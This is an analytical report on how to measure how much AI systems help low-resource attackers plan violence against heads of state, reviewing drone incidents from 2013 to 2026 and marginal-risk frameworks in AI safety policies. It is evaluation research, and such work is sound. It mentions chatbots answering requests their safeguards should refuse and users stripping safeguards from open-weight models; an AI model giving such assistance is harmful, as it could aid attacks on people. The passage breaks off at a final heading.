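# How much AI helps low-resource attackers who target political leaders, and how to measure it

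## What it means for AI to give an attacker uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. The term is often used in discussions of misuse, especially of biological weapons and hacking, but it applies equally to violence against political leaders. Lone individuals and small groups have used or planned to use commercial drones and other cheap technology against heads of state and government, and in some plots the attackers also used AI.

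In such cases, evidence that the attacker used AI does not show that the AI made a difference, because the attacker might have done the same thing with a search engine, a manual or a knowledgeable friend.

The counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case if the AI system had not been available. Investigators can't observe this, so they can only reconstruct it from what the attacker knew, owned and had tried before using it. The baseline is more general and describes what attackers can achieve with the tools, information and help they already have. Uplift is measured from the baseline, so setting it too low overstates how much the AI system helps, and setting it too high does the reverse.

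*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools, meaning public documents, search engines and off-the-shelf software, already allow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an uplift study in similar terms. People attempt a task with an AI system, and researchers compare the results with a baseline such as internet access without AI. Participants who do the task without the AI system form the control group.

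The baseline for measuring uplift is hard to set. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One noted that in studies of AI coding assistants, programmers already had software that completed their half-typed lines, so any gain from the assistant was a gain over that software. The baseline also shifts over time. As AI is built into everyday tools, people "without AI" have more and more of it anyway, and the extra gain from a newer model gets harder to detect. Beginners' starting ability can also be disputed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the baseline for novices in biology as a major point of disagreement until a randomised trial helped to establish it.

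The term "baseline" also has competing uses. Paskov and colleagues use it only for the reference point that lets readers compare results across studies or over time, and call the comparison within a single study a "control condition". According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these experiments, other writers use "baseline" for a measurement of the same participants before they receive the AI system. That measurement cannot replace a control group, because people may improve between two attempts for reasons unrelated to AI.

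The period in question also differs, because an investigator asks about one past case, while a government deciding what to do about a new model wants to know how well people would perform a few years from now, once they have learned to use it. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people often conflate this later performance with present performance.

### Which attacker, and which part of the attack

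A low-resource attacker is an individual or small group without state backing, military training or large funds. A political leader here means a head of state or government. The definition is narrow because these leaders have professional protection, so evidence from attacks on other people may not apply well to them.

The meaning of uplift depends on who the attacker is. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, calls uplift "not well defined". It proposes stating the attacker's identity, motives and resources first, then basing the definition on them. For a low-skill lone actor with limited resources, uplift might mean being able to finish a task with poor supplies and no new equipment. An experiment that gives participants expensive software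 would reveal little about such an attacker, however large the gain it measured.

The size of the gain probably also differs between attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological threats, gives a rough ordering. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills to put the same information to practical use. States may gain least in relative terms because they start from a high baseline, although even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. The review deals with laboratory work, so the same proportions may not hold for drones, but there too a result for one kind of attacker is a poor guide to another.

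An attack also consists of many tasks, and AI could make one easier while leaving the rest no easier. An attack step is a broad category of task, such as gathering information or obtaining equipment. In computer security, the Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) took a similar approach, breaking down the question of whether generative AI can help hackers by phase of attack and type of attacker. For biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure.

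Uplift at a step describes only a change in attackers' ability. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already create, given existing defences. If AI speeds up a step that was never holding attackers back, the uplift at that step may be large but the marginal risk close to zero.

### Use, assistance and uplift

Public debate tends to merge three claims: that an attacker used AI, that a chatbot gave assistance, and that the attacker became more capable. Here, assistance means that a chatbot answered a request it should have refused, whether or not the answer made anyone more capable. Safeguards are the measures that make an AI system refuse harmful requests or let its provider detect harmful use. A case of assistance is therefore evidence that safeguards were missing or failed.

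An invented example shows the difference between using AI, getting assistance from it and getting uplift from it. Mara and Jonas buy the same flat-pack bookcase from a shop that makes money from an assembly service and has set up its website chatbot to turn away questions about assembly. Jonas asks anyway, and the chatbot gives him all twelve steps correctly. Mara follows the leaflet in her box, which contains the same steps. An hour later, they have equally good bookcases. Jonas used AI, and the chatbot gave assistance because it answered a question the shop wanted it to refuse. But his uplift is zero, because he could have built the same bookcase in the same hour using the leaflet in his own box.

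Small changes to the story would change whether AI gave Jonas uplift. If the boxes had contained no leaflets and he had nowhere else to look, the same answer might have enabled him to build the bookcase. If the chatbot had gotten step four wrong and Jonas had spent the evening taking the bookcase apart, AI would have made him worse at the job. If he had owned no screwdriver, he couldn't have built it even with a perfect answer. He might also have gotten uplift without assistance by asking a question the shop had no reason to forbid, such as how to check whether a floor is level.

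The counterfactual is how Jonas himself would have done without the chatbot. Mara is a poor stand-in for him because she may simply be better with her hands. Experimenters deal with this problem by randomly assigning many people to each condition. A real plot has only one attacker and no one to compare him with.

Vaccaro and colleagues criticise red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, because the exercise ends as soon as the harmful content appears. Testers rarely ask whether a user could act on that content, or what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to ask whether a model meaningfully increases the harm its users can do. A failed safeguard may still matter a great deal to the company responsible for it, and it can be a sign of worse problems to come, but it is weak evidence of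 what the model enabled the user to do.

Even a correct answer that the user could not have found elsewhere may not give them uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish gains in knowledge from what they call real uplift, a rise in practical skill that lets an inexperienced person perform a complex technical task competently. Someone may be able to describe a task but not carry it out, especially if they have never done anything like it.

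Hacking is a recent example of attackers using AI with little sign of uplift. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports the view of Selena Larson, a researcher at the security firm Proofpoint, that attackers' reliance on AI has led to many mistakes, with little evidence of greater sophistication. This is one specialist's reading, not a controlled comparison, and it leaves open what more skilled attackers could do with the same models. But it is enough to show that attackers can use AI heavily without becoming more capable.

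The fact that an attacker used AI and performed well does not show that the AI helped. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against the same inference in workplaces, because people who take up AI may differ in motivation from those who do not, and that difference could explain their better results. Similarly, an attacker who is thorough enough to consult a chatbot may be thorough about everything else. A single case can sometimes rule out a contribution from AI, for example when records show that the attacker had finished a step before asking about it, but showing that AI did contribute takes much more evidence.

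### Chatbots, agents and the software in a drone

Some of the confusion comes from the breadth of the term "AI". Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks and do not specialise in one function. Chatbots are the familiar form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and interact with its surroundings, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. Someone who consults a chatbot still has to do the work, while an agent can take over part of it, at least the part that happens on a computer.

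The software inside a drone differs from a chatbot. It may steady the aircraft or keep it on a route, and the owner may never think of it as AI. People still use evidence about one in arguments about the other. An army's use of drones with onboard AI doesn't show that a chatbot can make a beginner more capable, nor does a chatbot's high mark in an engineering exam show how well a drone steers itself. To measure what a chatbot adds, one would compare the same person with and without it. Measuring what the onboard software adds would take the same comparison with a pilot. Once that software comes as standard in a product anyone can buy, it belongs to the baseline, and improvements in it can make attackers more capable without any help from a chatbot.

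The line between general-purpose AI and robotics or navigation software is somewhat blurred. Bengio and colleagues list several robotics and navigation systems among their examples of general-purpose AI, and describe models that take in images and plain-language instructions and return motor commands. A claim about "AI and drones" therefore needs to specify which system did what, and for whom.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, use and modify, because its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers cannot take back such a model once they release it or monitor what people do with it, and that malicious users can remove its safeguards.

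### The dispute over the word

Researchers disagree about the word "uplift" because it presumes that AI improves performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main label for that reason. Access to AI may also leave performance unchanged or reduce it, and the concern is that calling experiments "uplift studies" makes improvement the default assumption and affects how researchers design, analyse and report them. The paper's preferred term is "treatment effect", which covers changes in either direction.

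Paskov and colleagues accept much of this but still use the term. They call "human uplift" a "misnomer" because some of the studies find no improvement, but they note that governments, companies and researchers are settling on it. Vaccaro and colleagues also use the term, and they express uplift as a ratio that can show no gain.

*Principles and Guidelines* found that leading organisations mean different things by "uplift". The research organisation RAND applied the term to any increase in human performance from access to AI, whereas the UK's AI Safety Institute tied it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant changes in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no human user in the comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) also reports no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift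 for a novice.

The objection seems right about experiments, which must allow for a zero or negative result. It has less force in discussions of attackers, because people fear an increase in their ability and want a word for it. A trial measures the effect of access to AI, and it is sensible to call that effect uplift only if it is an improvement.

*Principles and Guidelines* also includes a template for stating such a result, which works well for testing looser claims. It requires the claimant to specify the people, the task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the change, the counterfactual and the period. The claim "Novices with this chatbot completed the task more often over two days than novices with only the internet" lacks only the size of the change and its margin of error. The claim "The attacker used a chatbot, so AI made the attack possible" lacks a counterfactual.

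## Drone attacks and plots against leaders since 2013

Seven widely reported cases since 2013 involve a drone and a head of state or government. Five took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are direct evidence about the baseline without present-day chatbots. The drones did contain flight software, but it came with the product and every buyer had it.

The two most recent cases are alleged plots from 2025 and 2026. The published accounts described below do not mention the accused using AI. This is weak evidence that they used none, because early reports of an arrest rarely cover everything on a suspect's phone, and prosecutors need not mention a chatbot if they can prove the charge without it.

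### Three flights without an attack, 2013 to 2015

On 15 September 2013, a week before Germany's federal election, a small commercial drone flew up to a stage in Dresden where Chancellor Angela Merkel was campaigning and came down in front of her. The Pirate Party, a small rival party that campaigned against state surveillance, took responsibility and said it wanted Merkel to feel what it was like to be watched by a drone. Police briefly detained the operator. Nobody was hurt, and the party seems to have given the operator only a cause and some publicity.

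In an article on the website of the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), a research and advocacy group, Oleg Vornik, chief executive of DroneShield, starts the history of commercial drones and heads of state with that rally. It is a reasonable starting point, although his company sells protection against drones and Merkel was a head of government, not a head of state.

In January 2015 a commercial drone crashed overnight in the grounds of the White House while President Barack Obama was in India. The operator, an off-duty employee of a US intelligence agency, contacted the Secret Service the next morning and said he had been flying it for fun and had lost control. Federal prosecutors decided that March not to charge him. Nobody has suggested that he was acting for the government or anyone else.

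Three months later, staff in Tokyo found a commercial drone on the roof of the prime minister's office. It carried a trace of radioactive material, which officials judged too weak to harm anyone. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe was abroad. A 40-year-old man, who appears to have acted alone, turned himself in two days after the discovery and said he had been protesting against nuclear power. In 2016 a Tokyo court convicted him of obstructing official business and gave him a suspended prison sentence.

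These flights don't quite belong at the head of a list of drone attacks on leaders, where people often put them. They show that ordinary people could get commercial drones and fly them well enough to cause a scare, without help from an expert or a chatbot. They are not evidence that the same people could have carried out an attack, which would have required further tasks that none of them tried. Nor do they show how many people with access to a drone would want to hurt anyone. The Dresden and Tokyo pilots wanted attention, and the White House pilot apparently had no purpose.

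### Caracas, August 2018

On 4 August 2018, Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, was speaking to hundreds of soldiers on live television when explosions interrupted him. His interior minister, Néstor Reverol, said attackers had sent two commercial drones carrying explosives towards the president. Neither drone reached Maduro, but the government said seven soldiers were injured.

Firefighters at the scene reported a gas explosion in a nearby flat, but video that emerged later appeared to show a drone exploding in the air. Some of the government's critics suspected that Maduro had staged the event as an excuse to purge disloyal officials and journalists. David Smilde, an analyst at WOLA, disagreed because he thought the attack looked too amateurish to have been staged for political gain. The article on WOLA's site treats his view as confirmation that this was the first use of a drone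 against a head of state.

Smilde's remark is too weak to support that conclusion. He made it soon after the event, and a government staging an attack could have made it look amateurish. A better reason to doubt the staging theory is that the broadcast showed rows of soldiers running away, which hurt Maduro's image. A real attack seems more likely, though the staging theory persists.

It is less clear who carried out the attack. A little-known group claimed responsibility and said its members were soldiers and civilians. In 2019 a man who said he had helped organise the attack told CNN that army defectors had carried it out after preparing in Colombia. Maduro blamed the political opposition, financiers in Florida and Juan Manuel Santos, the outgoing president of Colombia. Santos's office denied the accusation.

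In August 2022 a Venezuelan court convicted 17 people, making Caracas the only case here in which a court has convicted anyone of trying to kill a leader with a drone. Juan Requesens, an opposition legislator, received eight years, and the longest sentences were 30 years. The convictions leave open who was behind the attack. They are much weaker evidence than convictions in most countries would be, because Requesens's party said that security agents had coerced the confession they released on video, and United Nations investigators had reported in 2021 that Venezuela's judges lacked independence from the government.

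The authorities seem to have learned of the 2018 attack when the public did, on live television. Whoever carried it out had no help from an AI chatbot, because none capable of helping was available that year.

### Baghdad, November 2021

On 7 November 2021, drones carrying explosives attacked the Baghdad residence of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. He survived, but the attack wounded several of his guards. Parties close to Iran had just lost many of their seats in a parliamentary election, and their supporters had clashed with security forces in Baghdad two days earlier.

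No group claimed responsibility. Iraqi security officials and people close to the militias told Reuters that at least one militia backed by Iran had carried out the attack. The militias denied it, some of their allies suggested it was staged, and Iran's government condemned it. Iraqi investigators published preliminary findings later that month without naming a culprit, and no conviction has become public.

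This is the clearest case of a drone attack on a sitting head of government, because few outside observers doubt that it happened. It is also the least relevant to low-resource attackers. If the officials were right, the people responsible belonged to an armed organisation with years of combat experience and the backing of a foreign state, and would have had their own specialists to consult.

### Antwerp, October 2025

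On 9 October 2025, Belgian federal police searched four homes in Antwerp and arrested three young men. Federal prosecutors suspected them of planning a jihadist-inspired attack on politicians with a drone carrying explosives, according to Belga News Agency's *Three young men arrested in Antwerp over alleged terror plot targeting politicians*. Police soon released one of the three for lack of evidence. A court kept the other two, then aged 18 and 23, in custody, according to The Brussels Times' *Terror suspects who planned attack on Belgian PM will remain in prison*. Prosecutors have charged them with attempted terrorist murder, preparing a terrorist crime and involvement in a terrorist group.

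Prosecutors have described a less advanced plan than the word "attempted" suggests. Police found an improvised explosive device in one suspect's home, but bomb-disposal experts judged that it was not yet usable. Johan Platteau, a defence lawyer, disputes that it was anywhere near ready. *Belgium PM was target of foiled jihadi attack plot* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025) quotes prosecutors as citing only "indications" that the men intended to build a drone.

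There is also disagreement about whether the prime minister was a target. Rose (2025) reported at the time for *The National* that prosecutors had declined to name the intended victims. But The Brussels Times' *Terrorist assassination plot against Belgian PM foiled* reported that the foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, and the defence minister, Theo Francken, had publicly confirmed that Prime Minister Bart De Wever was a target. Press reports also named the mayor of Antwerp and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders as targets.

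Platteau, for the defence, maintains that the case file contains nothing to indicate that the prime minister was a target, and Koen Blomme, who represents the older man, says his client never mentioned De Wever or Wilders by name. Ministers may have seen intelligence that is not in the file, or they may have spoken too soon, on the day of the arrests and with a shaken colleague in mind. If the defence is right, the case would still be an alleged drone plot against politicians, but it would not belong on a list of plots against heads of government.

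Platteau says the original tip came from the FBI, and Belgium's interior minister, Bernard Quintin, confirmed to a parliamentary committee that the investigation grew out of international cooperation. Neither has publicly said what the tip contained. If it came from the men's online activity, it could bear on whether they used AI, but that is a guess.

Aktualności.BE's *Proces młodych dżihadystów w Antwerpii* (2026), a Polish-language summary of Belgian press coverage, gives 8 December 2026 as the opening day of the two men's trial. The men, now 19 and 24, deny planning an attack, and the law presumes them innocent until there is a verdict.

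In April 2025 a court convicted five people over an earlier plan, from 2023, to attack De Wever when he was mayor of Antwerp. Camino Gonzalez mentions no drone in that plan, and this report does not count mayors as political leaders. The drone allegation has not led to a conviction, though the two cases are easy to confuse.

### Washington, June 2026

On 14 June 2026, the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts promoter, held a show on the White House lawn to mark 250 years of American independence. President Donald Trump attended, and the show passed without incident. Two days later, US authorities announced that they had stopped a plot to attack it with firearms and drones carrying explosives. The FBI learned of a possible threat on 10 June, according to *FBI says it thwarted plot to use drones, snipers* (Goudsward, 2026).

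The number of accused grew over the following month. The Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot to Attack* announced arrests in Ohio, Missouri, Nebraska and California. The FBI then arrested two more men, one of whom had allegedly conspired with others to obtain and fly the drones, according to the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri*. Agents arrested an eighth man in West Virginia in July. On 9 July, a grand jury in Columbus, Ohio, indicted all eight on two counts, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot*: conspiracy to provide material support to terrorists, and conspiracy to commit murder on federal territory and to murder a federal official.

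Columbia Gorge News, a local newspaper in the American Northwest, reported that the alleged targets included Trump, Vice President JD Vance, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the businessman Elon Musk. Two of the four are political leaders as defined here. Prosecutors say the accused believed fringe conspiracy theories and hoped to destabilise the government. Their alleged grievances included corruption, the handling of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and data centres' water use. The grievance about data centres suggests that AI may have been part of the motive, at least indirectly, but does not show whether AI helped them.

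Nobody has publicly linked the group to a foreign state or an established organisation. At least one of the eight, a 19-year-old, had met his alleged associates online. His parents told the authorities that he planned to leave that weekend to join the group. According to WYSU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026), the family's tip started the investigation. Officials said he had recently spent about $3,000 of his high school graduation money on weapons and supplies.

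It is unclear how close the group came to an attack. The indictment alleges that the plot began in May and that the men acquired weapons, explosives and drones. Asked how close they had come, Dominick Gerace, the US attorney in charge, said "that's never going to be clear" because the authorities had intervened, though he thought at least some of them had probably been on their way to Washington. A lawyer for one of the accused spoke of his client's "naivety, lack of sophistication, and judgment". Prosecutors have reason to overstate the group's abilities and defence lawyers have reason to understate them, so neither description is much use for measuring what the men could do.

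Two of the eight pleaded not guilty on 16 July, when most of the others were still awaiting transfer to Ohio, according to JC Post's *2 charged in plot to attack the White House UFC event* (2026), an Associated Press report. The judge set their trial for 14 September, but it is unclear whether it began that day. The existence of the plot and all its details therefore remain allegations.

### Who counts as a low-resource attacker

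Each part of the definition of a low-resource attacker, from state backing to group size, causes trouble in at least one real case.

State backing looks like the easiest criterion to apply. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Israel warned US of possible attack on Donald Trump using drones* (2026) reported a warning from Israel's intelligence service that Iran might target Trump and other senior officials. Such a plot would be state-backed, however cheap the drones were, and a commercial chatbot would probably add little to what the state's engineers knew. But the warning reached the press through unnamed officials, and so far there is no accused person and no public evidence. Israel was also not a neutral party. The report belongs in a discussion of threats to leaders, but it shouldn't count as an attack or a confirmed plot.

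The Baghdad case is harder to classify because the suspected attackers were militias, not a state. Many of Iraq's Iran-backed militias formally belong to a state body and draw government salaries, while also receiving weapons and training from Iran. Excluding only attackers who wear a national uniform would wrongly count these militias as low-resource. The relevant test for measuring uplift is whether attackers could call on a state's money, equipment or experts, and the suspected militias fall well outside the definition because they could.

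The attackers were not clearly low-resource in any of the competing accounts of the Caracas incident. If Maduro's government was right, they had rich backers abroad and perhaps a foreign president's support. If the man who spoke to CNN was right, they were army defectors with military training. If the sceptics were right, there was no attack. Yet writers on terrorism often use Caracas as their main example of what anyone can now do with cheap drones.

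It is safer to leave Caracas out of the low-resource baseline than to assume that anyone could have done the same. Military training should count where it helps with an attack step. Experience with explosives plainly would help, but a year spent guarding a warehouse might not, and the public knows too little about what the defectors had done in the army to say which applies. The definition may still be too strict here, because most soldiers in 2018 had never flown a commercial drone and a civilian hobbyist may well have been the better pilot.

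Training also features in the Antwerp and Washington cases. The older Belgian suspect had studied cybersecurity and the younger one attended a school with a defence and security programme, according to Aktualności.BE. The American defendants allegedly practised shooting and combat among themselves, as Columbia Gorge News reports. Neither group's training was close to military service, so both still seem to fit the description of low-resource attackers. But applying the results of an uplift study of complete beginners to these men would mean assuming that they started with no relevant skills or knowledge.

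Low-resource attackers differ in how much money and how many people they have. If all eight men in the Washington case had spent as much as the 19-year-old, the total would be $24,000, which is a lot for a teenager but very little for an organisation. Eight people can also divide the work, and a chatbot might add less to a group that already has a member who knows the subject. The term "small group" therefore covers attackers with rather different baselines, and researchers should state which kind they are studying.

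| Case | Intent to harm a leader | How far it went | Low-resource attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, 2013 | None alleged | Flight near the leader | Probably, but a stunt |
| White House, 2015 | None alleged | Crash in the grounds | Probably, but an accident |
| Tokyo, 2015 | None alleged | Landing on the office roof | Probably, but a protest |
| Caracas, 2018 | Yes, unless staged | Explosions during a speech | Probably not |
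| Baghdad, 2021 | Yes, though militias deny involvement | Explosion at the residence | No, if Iraqi officials are right |
| Antwerp, 2025 | Alleged; target disputed | Arrests before any flight | Probably |
| Washington, 2026 | Alleged | Arrests before the event | Probably |

In these seven cases, the people who were probably low-resource either flew a drone without trying to hurt anyone or allegedly planned an attack and never launched it. The two attacks that went ahead appear to have come from people with military training or state backing. With so few cases, this pattern may be due to chance, but the record contains no clear example of a low-resource attacker sending a drone carrying explosives at a political leader, with or without AI.

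### What so few cases can show

The well-documented Dresden and Tokyo cases are enough to show that a person does not need AI to get a commercial drone and fly it near a leader's stage or office. If Caracas was a real attack, it shows that a group does not need AI to send drones carrying explosives at a president. Anyone who argues that chatbots have made drone attacks on leaders possible has to say which attackers they mean, because some attackers could already mount one.

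These cases are too few to give a precise success rate for drone attacks on leaders. None of the seven killed a leader, and four allegedly involved an intention to do so. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and attempts do not affect each other, the chance that all four fail is (1 − *p*)⁴, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.53. Four failures are therefore compatible with a method that works half the time. Only two of the four reached the point of launch, and the same calculation for two failures allows a success rate of up to about 78%. Researchers who count attacks on leaders by every kind of weapon have far more cases.

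Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the cases that became public as a fair sample. A drone that comes down in front of a chancellor always makes the news, but a plot does so only if someone discovers it and the authorities announce it. Some people must have considered such an attack and given up, and others may have prepared one that police ended quietly, for example by charging them with a lesser offence. Belgium's federal prosecutors opened 80 terrorism investigations in 2025 by Ann Fransen's count, more than in the whole of 2024, and most will never be as well known as the one in Antwerp.

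The record of discovered plots could make attackers look weaker or stronger than they are, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Attackers may look too weak because less competent plotters are easier to catch. A 19-year-old whose parents know about his travel plans, for example, is easier to catch than a man who lives alone and tells nobody. But the record also leaves out undiscovered plots that collapsed because the planner lost interest or couldn't manage the work. There may be many more of those, and including them would make attackers look weaker still.

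The public record of successful attacks is probably more complete than the record of plots. It contains no case of a low-resource attacker killing or badly injuring a president with a drone, and such an attack would be very hard to hide, so there has probably never been one. The reason is less certain. It could be a lack of ability, good protection, good police work or a shortage of people who want to try.

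Early arrests add a further difficulty, because when police stop a plot, no one can find out whether it would have worked, as Gerace pointed out in Ohio. A guilty verdict wouldn't show this either. Under US law, people can be guilty of conspiracy if they agreed to commit a crime and took some step towards it, even if their plan could never have succeeded. The jury in the Washington case will have to decide what the men agreed to do, but it won't have to assess how capable they were of doing it, which a baseline requires.

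The timing of the two alleged plots by probable low-resource attackers also doesn't show whether AI contributed, because two allegations are too few to separate its effect from other changes in the same period. The plots came within nine months of each other, when chatbots had become everyday tools. But over the same years commercial drones became more common, and wars filled the news with footage of them, which could have given people the idea without any help from AI. Police also had more reason to look for drone plots, and prosecutors had more reason to mention drones when they found them.

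The trials in Antwerp and Ohio could still produce better evidence than the arrests did. Investigators normally examine suspects' phones and computers, and if either group consulted a chatbot, the logs would show what they asked and when. Researchers could compare those logs with the dates on which the suspects bought things, learned things or got stuck, and roughly estimate how the plot would have gone without the chatbot. The courts would first have to make the material public, which they may be reluctant to do in a terrorism case.

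## What attackers could do without AI

The claim that a chatbot makes attackers more capable is unclear without a baseline, meaning what the attackers would have used instead. This could be no technology at all, ordinary internet search, last year's AI models, or help from another person. The same AI system can look important compared with one baseline and trivial compared with another.

Suppose 100 beginners use a new chatbot to try to fix the same fault in a washing machine over a weekend, and 55 succeed. The table gives invented results for similar groups of 100 with other kinds of help.

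| Help available | Repairs per 100 beginners | Difference the new chatbot makes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +50 |
| Internet search | 40 | +15 |
| Last year's chatbot | 52 | +3 |
| A friend who repairs appliances | 70 | −15 |

The chatbot multiplied the success rate by eleven but added only three repairs per hundred, so a newspaper could truthfully report the first figure and the company that makes the chatbot could truthfully report the second.

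A baseline of no technology is nearly always too low, because almost everyone who might plan an attack has a phone. Internet search is more realistic and matches what most people had before chatbots. But search engines now include AI-written answers, so researchers have to specify which year's internet they mean. A company deciding whether to release a new model can sensibly compare it with last year's models, because attackers could already use those.

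Help from another person is the hardest baseline to set. A knowledgeable friend may be better than any chatbot, but many lone attackers have no such friend, and anyone they ask might call the police. A chatbot that is worse than an expert could therefore still help someone with no expert to ask, although its provider might also report the user.

AI companies have chosen different baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared the safety policies in force in October 2025. Amazon's policy was to assess whether a model gave "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. Microsoft's baseline included open-weight models already available. Meta's most serious category applied only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model,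 so it would exclude a model that made an attack far easier but not newly possible.

Naming the baseline does not establish how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised a threshold worded almost exactly like Amazon's for not defining "material".

The most useful main baseline for low-resource attackers is internet search as it was before chatbots, because the public mostly wants to know how much AI as a whole has added. A comparison with last year's models is also worth reporting, but it measures only what AI has added since then.

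### Six questions about marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known method for such comparisons. It presents a six-part framework for assessing how much open-weight models add to the risk from misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The framework adapts threat modelling, a practice from computer security, and also works for closed chatbots if the analyst changes the baseline.

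The analyst first specifies who would misuse the model, with what resources, and in what way. "Terrorists could use AI to attack politicians" is too vague, because a teenager with savings and a militia with a state sponsor would need different things from a chatbot.

The analyst next estimates how much risk exists without the model. For attacks on leaders, this estimate has to draw on past attacks and plots, including those that had nothing to do with drones. The analyst then asks what defences already exist. Kapoor and colleagues cite spam filters and laws against abusive images. Political leaders have bodyguards, and police investigate threats against them.

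Once the analyst has those answers, they can look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. If a model writes fraudulent emails that ordinary filters catch as easily as human-written ones, existing defences already deal with much of the problem. But the risk rises if the model makes something new possible or produces more harmful material than the authorities can handle.

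The fifth question is how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Defenders also adapt, sometimes by using the same AI models. Finally, the analyst has to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will learn to use them.

News reports that an attacker consulted a chatbot usually answer only the first of these questions, and research is sometimes not much more complete. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from disinformation to biological weapons, they judged six incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues considered those studies insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

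They also applied the framework to two cases. They found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use AI as well. Open models added considerable risk when used to make fake sexual images of real people, because they let non-experts produce images of a specific person and there was no easy defence. AI systems have become far better at finding software flaws since that assessment was made in early 2024, so an analyst would have to ask the same questions again today.

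Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits. It also covers only known kinds of misuse. For violence against leaders, the bigger problem is probably that there is little evidence for answering the fourth question.

### Small steps and large totals

The main criticism of marginal risk is that small increases can add up to a large one. In the washing-machine example, suppose new chatbots let beginners complete three more repairs per hundred each year for five years. A company that ignored any yearly gain below five would approve every new chatbot, yet by the end beginners would complete 15 more repairs per hundred than with internet search alone.

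*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem in terms of two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which they used, and it warns that under a post-AI baseline each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. As a remedy, *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposed that companies or regulators first set the level of risk they will tolerate, then compare each increase against that level.

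Williams and colleagues worry most about companies using a competitor's model as the baseline. At least six of the 13 organisations with published safety policies referred to some form of this idea. Under some of these policies, a company could weaken its safeguards if a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's policy added conditions, including that its safeguards would stay stronger than the rival's.

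The argument for this is that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. Williams and colleagues reply that attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. A company may also misjudge its rival, since it can't see all of the rival's safeguards. Williams and colleagues also fear that the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

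*Marginal risk is BS*, an essay from AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, rejects the whole approach as an excuse. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the essay argues, a second, equally careless laboratory does not make the first one's conduct acceptable. Developers could also get any increase in risk past a marginal test by dividing it into smaller steps.

This is a strong objection to using marginal risk to justify releasing a model, but a weak one to using it as a measurement. Anyone who wants to know whether chatbots have made attacks on leaders more likely has to subtract the risk that already existed. In Krueger's example of the laboratories, two parties create the same danger, and who is to blame is a separate question from how much danger each adds.

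The framework has spread despite these criticisms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers company safety policies especially valuable where a model offers more than existing tools do. But Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still failed to measure models systematically against existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise states that it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

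Some researchers have begun to estimate this baseline numerically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates each part of a harmful scenario first without language models and then with them. The first set of estimates relies heavily on base rates (how often such events have happened), along with case studies and expert review. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for hacking, with a baseline in which AI doesn't significantly help attackers. Because the method relies on base rates, it suits crimes that happen thousands of times a year better than attacks on presidents, which are rare.

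### How often people have attacked leaders

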